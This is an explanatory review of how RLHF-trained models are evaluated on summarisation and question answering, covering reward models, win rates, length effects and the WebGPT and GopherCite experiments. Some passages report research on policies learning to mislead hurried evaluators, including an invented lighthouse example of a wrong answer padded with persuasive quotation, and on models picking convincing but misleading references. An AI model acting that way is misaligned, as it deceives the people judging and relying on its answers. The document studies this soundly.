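# Evaluating RLHF-trained chatbots on summarisation and question answering: what gains from human feedback do and do not show

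## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what counts as a gain?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model so that people like its responses better. It uses preference data, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model to predict those judgements and then fine-tune the first to produce responses that the second scores highly. AI companies applied RLHF to summaries around 2020 and to general-purpose assistants soon afterwards. They commonly report the result as the share of comparisons in which people prefer the tuned model's response. How far that share measures accuracy as well as preference depends on how the training works.

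### From examples to preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out a version of the method that later work has largely followed, and used it to produce short summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used much the same steps to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an assistant for requests of all kinds.

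Training begins with imitation. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The Reddit summarisation model had a cheaper source of examples, because Reddit users often summarise their own long posts. The resulting model, called the supervised baseline, is trained on examples but not on preferences. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, imitation does not separate important errors from trivial ones. An invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym both count as departures from the example.

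Next, a labeller, who is paid to judge responses, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons of Reddit summaries. On a subset of the comparison tasks, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Careful people disagree on about a quarter of such choices, so no reward model could predict them perfectly.

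The reward model is a copy of the supervised baseline with a new final layer that returns a single number, the score, instead of text. Its training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, the two *y*'s are the labeller's preferred and rejected responses, and *r* is the score. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response one point lower. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries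 averaged zero.

The last step is to make the model that writes the responses, called the policy, score well. In the reinforcement-learning version, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity that PPO maximises has a penalty built in:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

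π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces response *y* to prompt *x*, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability under the supervised baseline (SFT is short for supervised fine-tuning). β is a positive number, chosen by the developers, that sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the baseline to write a certain response. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 that response loses 0.23 points. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point.

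Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's output, which might otherwise collapse into one kind of response. It also keeps that output close to the kind of text used to train the reward model. Outside that range, the reward model's score can keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

The score covers the whole response. A summary with four good sentences and one false one gets a single number, with no indication of which sentence is false.

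A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web. Their main evaluations used best-of-n, a method in which the model drafts several answers and only the one with the highest reward-model score goes to the user. They tried 4, 16 and 64 drafts. The method needs no training beyond the reward model, but it takes more computation for every answer.

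Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model was trained on, describes DPO as a way to avoid the reinforcement-learning loop of conventional RLHF.

### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused. Correctness is what the developers want, and establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit. Human approval is the judgement of an individual evaluator, who is typically in a hurry. Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate of that judgement. Only predicted approval is practical to compute at every step of training, so the policy learns to raise it.

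Human approval and the reward model's prediction of it can both rise while an answer stays wrong, as in this invented example. In a long passage, a lighthouse keeper retires in 1931 and, several pages later, the lighthouse closes in 1934. The question is when the lighthouse closed. Before preference training, the policy answers only "1931". Afterwards it still answers "1931", but adds a quotation about the keeper's last night on duty and an argument that the light could not have run without him. A labeller with three minutes finds the quotation in the passage and accepts the answer. The reward model, trained on many such choices, also scores the new response higher.

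The three need not diverge. If labellers can spot an error, they will tend to reject the response that contains it, the reward model will learn to score such responses lower, and the policy will produce fewer of them. Training on preferences should therefore improve correctness most where mistakes are easy to see, with less reason to expect improvement where checking is slow or needs expertise.

Correctness also means different things in summarisation and question answering. A summary is faithful if the source text supports everything in it, while an answer is factually accurate if what it says is true. A faithful summary of a mistaken post will repeat the mistake, so a summary that corrects the mistake without saying so is accurate but unfaithful.

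### Win rates

The usual measure of a gain is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system's response is preferred to another's. Ties normally count as half a win, as they do for Nakano and colleagues. If labellers compare two systems on 1,000 prompts and prefer the first on 600, the second on 300 and neither on 100, the first system's win rate is 65%.

Win rates and reward scores are two forms of the same quantity, because the loss above treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first response:

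$$P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big)$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a predicted chance of winning of σ(1), or about 73%. Half a point gives 62%, two points give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. These predictions apply to a single pair of responses and are only as good as the reward model. An overall win rate averages over many prompts, so different patterns of leads can produce the same figure. A system could reach 73% by leading by one point on every prompt, or by leading by three points on half the prompts and tying on the rest.

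Even an exact win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning responses are. One system might win 70% of its comparisons through slightly smoother wording, while another might win 70% by removing serious errors. The win rate also doesn't show in what respect the responses are better. To find out, Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Their accuracy rating measured faithfulness, meaning whether the statements in the summary also appeared in the post.

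The choice of opponent matters just as much. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing a few examples of good behaviour, the same InstructGPT model's win rate fell to 71 ± 4%. In log-odds, its lead shrank from about 1.7 to 0.9, so the better prompt removed nearly half of the apparent gain. Other experiments compare a policy with human-written summaries, the most popular answer on Reddit, or the supervised baseline. Of these, only the comparison with the supervised baseline comes close to measuring what the preference training added.

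A win rate also depends on who judges the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

### The tasks

Much of the evidence on summarisation and question answering comes from five datasets, only some of which have an answer key for checking responses.

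Three of them have no answer key, and evaluation rests largely on human judgement. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") consists of Reddit posts with summaries by their posters. Stiennon and colleagues cut it from about 3 million posts to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would influence the judgements less. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with reference summaries. Copying sentences straight from the article already does well there, so the same researchers trained on Reddit and used the news articles only to test whether the skill carried over. ELI5 takes its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for paragraph-length explanations in simple terms.

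The other two have agreed answers. QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, and three to five people with no time limit decide the correct answer. Wen and colleagues reduced the four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and required the policy to argue for its choice. Their evaluators then had three minutes to decide which option was right, so each response can be scored for both correctness and approval.

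*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens to you if you smash a mirror. It scores truthfulness and informativeness separately. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so a gain on that score alone may reflect only more cautious answers.

### Preferences in current chatbots

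In the experiments with InstructGPT and the Reddit summaries, the supervised baseline and the tuned policy differed mainly in the preference training. This is seldom true of comparisons between today's chatbots, because developers now mix several kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three: human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Rubrics, used for open-ended tasks, are lists of written criteria that a model judge (a language model standing in for a human grader) applies one by one, combining the results into a score.

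Some developers use different rewards for different types of task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based checkers for science questions, and a reward model for tasks with no checkable answer. Nvidia mixes them more. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model trained first on 21 environments at once, covering mathematics, code, safety, chat and more, then on software engineering, and finally in a separate RLHF stage. The reward model trained on human preferences was used in both the first and last stages.

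Preferences can enter even earlier, through the supervised data. For the supervised chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia sampled several responses to each prompt from another company's model and used a reward model to pick the best. A supervised baseline trained on such data already reflects preferences, so comparing it with the final model would understate what preferences contributed.

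Elsewhere, the role of human feedback has shrunk. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy acts as the judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credited essentially all of the newer model's post-training gains to better synthetic data and environments, with a focus on tasks that a program can verify. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers.

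The stages also interact. In the *Olmo 3* (2025) experiments, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards worked best when it started from a model already trained with DPO. Such a gain comes from combining the two stages, so it can't be cleanly divided between them.

This limits what a public ranking can show about human feedback. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro. That is a win rate of about 67% on the usual Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) attributes the improvement to better data, more computation for reinforcement learning, changes to the algorithm and broader capabilities. The changes in training included verifiable and model-generated rewards, and the votes cannot show how much each of these factors contributed to the improvement.

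A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of the reward. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) describes two training runs on the same mixture of mathematics and chat prompts. In one, a reward model scored everything. In the other, a rule-based checker scored the mathematics and the reward model scored only the chat, so any difference between the resulting models comes from the reward on the mathematics. The run with a single reward model kept the gains in mathematics from training on mathematics alone and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks.

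## What did human feedback change in summaries?

People clearly preferred summaries from models trained on human feedback, mainly because those summaries covered more of what mattered in the source. The main evidence is the Reddit experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, which compared these models with supervised baselines and human-written summaries. It is harder to tell whether the summaries also became more accurate, because the researchers asked labellers to weigh accuracy against several other qualities.

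### The Reddit experiment

The researchers trained two policies on human feedback, one with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 6.7 billion. Their supervised baselines had up to 13 billion. In the main test, labellers read a Reddit post and chose between a model's summary and the reference summary, which the poster had written.

Labellers preferred the smaller feedback model's summaries to the references in 61% of comparisons. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times its size in 43%. If the log-odds formula from the previous section held exactly, the smaller feedback model would win about 67% of direct comparisons with that supervised model. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won roughly 70% of its comparisons with the references.

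Part of this gap comes from the supervised baselines' training data. The baselines learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, and a perfect imitator would win only 50% of comparisons with such summaries. The feedback models started from the same examples but then learned from tens of thousands of careful comparisons, which took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that in a fair test, labellers would have spent a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries for fine-tuning a supervised model, but they did not run this test because of the cost. The experiment therefore shows that preference training beat imitation of existing Reddit summaries, but paying people to write better examples might have produced some of the same gain.

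### Length

The feedback models also wrote longer summaries than the references. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) compared this kind of RLHF with training against unsupported statements, and also found that the RLHF summaries were noticeably longer than those of its supervised baseline. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries within the 48-token limit, so some of the gain might have come from length alone.

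To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. It predicts the labeller's choice from which two systems wrote the summaries and how long each summary is, and can be written as:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

Here *q* is a constant for each system, ℓ is the length of its summary and γ is the strength of the length effect. The regression estimates γ and each system's *q* from the data. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and gives the predicted win rate for summaries of the same length.

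Adjusting for length lowered the feedback models' win rates against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Its lead fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.62 in log-odds, so length accounted for about a quarter of it. Length explained more of the gap with the supervised baseline of the same size, about a third.

These are rough estimates. The regression assumes that doubling a summary's length has the same effect for every post and every system. Removing the effect of length also removes some real improvement, because a longer summary often wins by including something useful that the shorter one left out. But length clearly doesn't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers plotted quality against length, the larger feedback model beat the supervised baseline at every length.

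### Teaching labellers what to prefer

A year earlier, another OpenAI experiment had produced even higher win rates, but its researchers did not trust them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices for each task. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news.

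The model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, while skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers slightly preferred a simpler method that always copied the first three sentences. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

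Copying kept the summaries faithful. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised baseline. They also used feedback to train a version that started from the supervised baseline and copied much less. On Reddit posts, this version won 20% of its comparisons with the copying model, while the supervised baseline won only 3%. Of the new version's 30 Reddit summaries, 11 were accurate, compared with 8 for the baseline. The samples are small, but in this comparison feedback produced a large gain in preference with little or no gain in faithfulness.

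The labellers' choices also differed from the researchers' own. Each task offered four summaries, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another on 61% of the Reddit tasks. They agreed with labellers much less often, though the paper gives two figures for this, 38% and 46%. Ziegler and colleagues warned that evaluating a model with the same labellers who had trained it was "perilous", because the model might have learned to exploit their habits.

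Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously while the model trained, which made it easier to catch poor work. During paid training, labellers saw the researchers' choices and reasons and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Labellers also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, so that they would notice ambiguities. The researchers kept measuring agreement and dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

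This largely worked, as labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Chance agreement was now 50%, because each task offered only two summaries. The 77% figure comes from comparisons between summaries by the smaller supervised baseline. On the evaluations behind the main result, agreement was 73%. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, so at least some of the disagreement came from details that one person had missed or weighed differently.

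In some pairs, neither summary is better. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked at pairs in the same dataset that several people had judged. Votes split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip, both about whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones. In another pair, all 22 votes went to one summary. A training set that records only the winner of each comparison does not distinguish a near-tie from a clear win.

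High agreement means that the labellers applied the researchers' standard. How far their choices measured accuracy depends on what that standard was.

### Coverage and accuracy

The instructions for labellers listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Accuracy came third, after capturing the gist and being easy to read, so a labeller could follow the instructions and still choose a less accurate summary.

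Stiennon and colleagues picked an example to show this trade-off. A woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, and that her bridal party is hard to organise. One summary mentions both problems but wrongly describes her as having doubts about whether to try on dresses. The other accurately reports her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but leaves out the rest. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

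The feedback models beat the supervised baselines on all four of the separate 1-to-7 rating scales, with the clearest gain in coverage. Coverage also correlated closely with overall quality across models, while coherence was high for every model. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model received a perfect score for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

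Accuracy improved too, but the paper shows the average ratings only in bar charts, without giving the numbers. The scale was strict. A summary with even a minor detail absent from the post could score no higher than 5, and one substantial error lowered the score to 4.

Even so, a high accuracy score was easy to get, because a summary that says very little has few chances to be wrong. One post came from a woman who forgot to give her boss her schedule and got no shifts that week. Its title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", scored 7 for accuracy when used as a summary, but only 3 for coverage and 2 overall. The supervised baseline wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week, and scored 5 for accuracy. The larger feedback model made no factual errors and scored 7 for accuracy and 5 overall. Across the three Reddit posts with full ratings in the appendix, 19 of 21 summaries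 scored 7 for accuracy. Three posts are too few for an estimate, but if most summaries already get the top score, feedback can raise the average only slightly.

Unlike the 2019 model, the feedback models did not improve by copying more. The larger model's summaries had a 46% overlap with the posts, measured by shared word pairs, slightly below the supervised baseline's 49%. So the gain in coverage came from summaries mostly in the model's own words, with no loss of accuracy that labellers could detect.

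### News articles and weak references

When the Reddit-trained models summarised CNN/DailyMail articles, the summaries differed so much in length that Stiennon and colleagues used ratings instead of direct comparisons.

| Source of summary | Trained to summarise | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline, 6.7 billion parameters | Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |
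| Feedback model, 6.7 billion parameters | Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | News | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | – | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters | News | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | – | 475 | 6.23 |

Feedback on Reddit summaries raised quality on news by 0.84 points, almost to the level of a model of the same size trained on news. The summaries also became 48 characters longer, which would account for 0.2 to 0.4 points, based on the paper's estimates of how much each model's rating rises with every 100 extra characters. At least half the gain remains after allowing for length. The improvement was evidently not specific to Reddit or to relationship advice, which makes up about two-thirds of the Reddit dataset.

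The last row shows that copying the first three sentences of the article beat the human-written references, and did so slightly even after adjusting for length. The researchers reviewed the 20 of 143 cases in which labellers had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points higher. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were originally bullet-point highlights on the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that a model summarises as well as a person trying to write a good summary.

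Weak references also undermine ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time when comparing summaries from the supervised baselines, but did no better than chance on summaries from the feedback model. *Make The Most of Prior Data* (Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues, 2022) nonetheless simulated human preferences by favouring whichever summary had the higher ROUGE score. A gain measured this way shows that summaries are closer to the reference, but not necessarily that people prefer them.

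### Instruction-tuned models

By 2022, people could ask a general-purpose model for a summary without training it on summaries of that kind. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, fine-tuned to follow written requests, with two models whose training had included standard summarisation datasets. The models summarised 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. For each article, three people chose the best and worst summaries by their own standards.

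By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was among the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, while the next-best systems reached 36% and 30%. But on older benchmark articles, GPT-3's ROUGE scores were far lower than those of models trained to imitate the reference summaries. People also disagreed a good deal, and all three participants judging an article chose GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Participants were told to check the facts and mark down false summaries, but they didn't rate faithfulness separately, so the win rates combine it with other qualities.

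*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) did separate them. Three people marked each summary as faithful or not, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail and from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The table shows the results for the largest GPT-3 models, with and without five example summaries in the prompt.

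| Source of summary | Faithful, CNN/DailyMail | Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | Faithful, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 76% | 3.50 | 80% | 3.52 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 99% | 4.34 | 69% | 4.03 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no examples | 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 4.28 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, five examples | 98% | 4.49 | 77% | 4.33 |
| Existing references | 84% | 3.94 | 37% | 3.00 |

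Instruction tuning seems to have made summaries much more faithful when the prompt contained no examples. On CNN/DailyMail, though, five examples were enough to bring plain GPT-3 to the same level. Without them, it often ignored the instruction and wrote irrelevant text, which accounted for much of its apparent unfaithfulness. On XSum, examples made both the tuned model and plain GPT-3 less faithful, probably because only 37% of the reference summaries were faithful. A model that imitates unfaithful summaries will learn to write them, which may also explain part of the advantage of preference training over imitation.

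The share of this gain that came from human preferences is unknown. Both teams point out that OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained these models. Instruction tuning can consist of imitation, preference training or both.

To get a fairer human standard, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each. Raters judged 93% of these summaries faithful, against 64% of the existing reference summaries and 98% of the instruction-tuned model's. A new group of judges compared the writers' summaries directly with the model's at equal length and had no overall preference. Agreement between judges was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Individual judges had consistent preferences, but these largely cancelled out across the group. One judge had also written summaries for the project, and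 paraphrased freely in them. This judge still preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, although they copied much longer stretches of the article.

The two sets of summaries may still differ despite this even split. The split also shows how much the earlier wins over reference summaries depended on the references themselves.

### Chatbots against human writers in 2026

A more recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), favours the human writers. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on harder material, including very long documents, sets of documents and European legal texts in 24 languages. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked the five models' summaries and the human-written reference by overall quality.

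The references beat every model, with win rates from 66% to 90%. They led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. With freshly written human summaries, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset, so the references' lead was not a result of the models having seen the material before.

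Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overrated models because raters making a single overall choice can miss omissions when a summary is fluent. The split between the ratings fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the study's overall rankings also favoured the human summaries. Harder documents, better references and rating each quality separately could all have contributed to that result. The study also had no supervised baselines, so its results don't isolate the effect of human feedback. They do show that a model's summary can read better than a person's and still be less faithful to the source.

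Separate faithfulness ratings also have a weakness, in that people seem to accept some summaries because most of the sentences are right. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people apply that rule, using four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. Five language models judged each sentence separately. With all five models, the human labels in two of the collections matched the average of the sentence judgements better than they matched the strict rule. In the other two, this was true with three of the models.

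The researchers then looked for summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries called faithful in a collection based on CNN/DailyMail, 7% and 14% in two others, and 40% in the fourth. A person checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences against the sources and found that 61 were unfaithful. The 2% figure suggests that the high faithfulness ratings for short news summaries are roughly right, but on other material, a summary marked faithful by a person may well contain an unfaithful sentence.

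## What did human feedback change in answers to questions?

Human feedback made long answers more popular and, in one experiment, much more likely to be supported by a quoted source. There is less evidence that it made them truer. The two main early experiments, on OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, mostly measured preference and support. GopherCite's developers also checked the truth of one set of answers, given to questions designed to prompt false ones, and found that most of the answers labellers had accepted as supported were untrue.

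### Why long answers are hard to judge

Labellers can check a summary against its source text, but they may have only their own knowledge for checking a paragraph-long answer to an open question. The answer can contain ten claims, some technical and some vague, and Nakano and colleagues point out that judging them often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Labellers who research a question separately may also find different pages and reach different verdicts, which adds noise to the preference data.

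WebGPT and GopherCite have the model research its answers and quote its sources. The labeller then judges whether the quoted passages support the answer, which is easier than checking the answer independently and leaves less room for disagreement. But a reward model trained on these judgements learns to predict whether an answer will look well supported, and the source may be wrong, a joke or quoted out of context.

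### How WebGPT works

WebGPT uses a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives the question, the text of the current page and a summary of its actions so far. It replies with a single command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software saves each quotation with the title and domain of its page. When browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved quotations, then writes its answer. The researchers removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model could not copy answers from those sites.

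People using a graphical version of the same browser recorded about 6,200 demonstrations, which trained the supervised baseline. Labellers made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers, and 98% of the comparisons were for ELI5 questions. About 16,000 comparisons trained the reward models, and the researchers kept the rest for evaluation. Fifty-six contractors produced the demonstrations and comparisons, and five of them did about half the work.

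Each comparison took around ten minutes. In the full procedure, labellers rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose between the answers. They did no research of their own. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Their final choice was supposed to depend most on whether an answer contained unsupported information, whereas the instructions for Reddit summaries had put accuracy third.

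Much of this detail played no part in training. The reward model learned only from the final choice, and for most of the project labellers had to complete every step only 10% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, a rate similar to that for summaries.

### WebGPT's two win rates

The best WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-64 sampling. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators in 56% of comparisons, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers in 69%.

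The two figures come from different people following different instructions. For the comparison with the demonstrators, the researchers used the same detailed procedure that had produced the training data. For the comparison with Reddit, they worried that its criteria might not match what ordinary users want, and that citations would reveal which answer was the model's, since Reddit answers seldom have any. So they removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers and hired new labellers who had not seen the detailed instructions. These labellers received brief instructions to judge which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful overall, and to check doubtful claims with a search engine.

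Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful than the one with Reddit answers. Both WebGPT's and the demonstrators' answers had references, so labellers could check the claims. The detailed instructions also make it clearer what the labellers were rewarding. In the Reddit comparison, labellers could still have guessed which answer was WebGPT's from its style, even without citations. People also go to ELI5 for original, simple explanations, which the researchers did not want to measure, and many questions there receive only a few careless answers.

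The Reddit comparison has the advantage that its judges had not been trained in the criteria behind the reward model. The 56% figure shows that the model met those criteria slightly better than the human demonstrators, who had been given very similar ones. It doesn't show that the model was more accurate. Labellers judged factual accuracy from the references and rated WebGPT only about level with the demonstrators.

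### What feedback added to imitation

Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the supervised baseline in 68% of comparisons, and preferred the answers of a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to the baseline's in 58%. In log-odds, these gains are about 0.75 and 0.32, so reinforcement learning gained less than half as much as best-of-64. Combining the two methods improved little on best-of-n alone.

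If the log-odds of winning added up exactly across comparisons, the supervised baseline would have won about 37% of comparisons with the human demonstrators. By this rough estimate, selecting answers with the reward model raised WebGPT's win rate against the people it had imitated from clearly below half to slightly above half.

Best-of-64 has the advantage of more attempts, so it can visit many more websites and pick an answer after seeing what each search turned up. Nakano and colleagues also suggest that the reward model was harder to exploit through best-of-n selection because its training data came mainly from the supervised baseline and from best-of-n. Whatever the cause, the 68% reflects extra computation for every answer as well as human feedback.

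The researchers also had to tune the baseline carefully, adjusting how long it trained on the demonstrations and how much randomness it used when writing. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. Without this tuning, they would have credited human feedback with an improvement that imitation could also achieve.

These are all gains in preference. Nakano and colleagues believe that WebGPT also invents fewer facts than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly, because labellers struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. The reward model also had little chance to learn about such errors. The researchers warn that the procedure encourages a model to pick references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

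On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures, even when GPT-3 was given a prompt that led it to answer "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it replied that you might cut yourself. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it found an unreliable page and answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

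Nakano and colleagues attribute the better scores to the use of reliable sources, which Bing's filtering and their own instructions both encouraged. But GPT-3 had no browser, and the comparison leaves out the supervised baseline. The improvement therefore comes from web access, imitation and human feedback together, and how much each contributed is unknown.

### GopherCite and the quoted passage

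Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made checking easier still. Their system, GopherCite, sends the user's question to Google unchanged, drafts several answers from the pages that come back, and returns the draft with the highest reward-model score. Each answer comes with one passage, which the software forces to be an exact quotation from the page, so the labeller has only a short text to read and the model can't make it up.

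Labellers judged each answer in two ways:

- An answer is *plausible* if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- It is *supported* if the quoted passage is enough to convince the labeller that the whole answer is true. Labellers were to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false or needed more information to be convinced.

An answer can be plausible without being supported by the evidence it quotes, and the reverse. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that makes this claim. That answer is supported, but it doesn't address the question. When asked on which day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave an exact date but quoted lines that contain no date, so the answer is plausible but unsupported.

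The main measure was the share of answers that were both plausible and supported. The researchers used 115 items from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions with short answers, and 121 from ELI5. The table gives percentages with 90% confidence intervals.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline, one draft | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one draft | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
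| Supervised baseline, best-of-64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8 ± 6.7 (n = 64) | 66.9 ± 7.0 (n = 16) |
| Dataset's own answer and evidence | 83.5 ± 5.7 | – |

Most of the improvement came from choosing among drafts. Best-of-64 raised the baseline's score by about 30 percentage points on Natural Questions and 21 on ELI5. Reinforcement learning added about 10 points to a single draft on each dataset, but there were so few questions that the intervals overlap. Reinforcement learning combined with best-of-n did worse than the baseline on Natural Questions and better on ELI5, but neither difference is clear.

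The baseline was trained on the model's own answers, filtered to keep those that labellers had found plausible and supported. The gains in the table therefore understate how much human judgement contributed overall.

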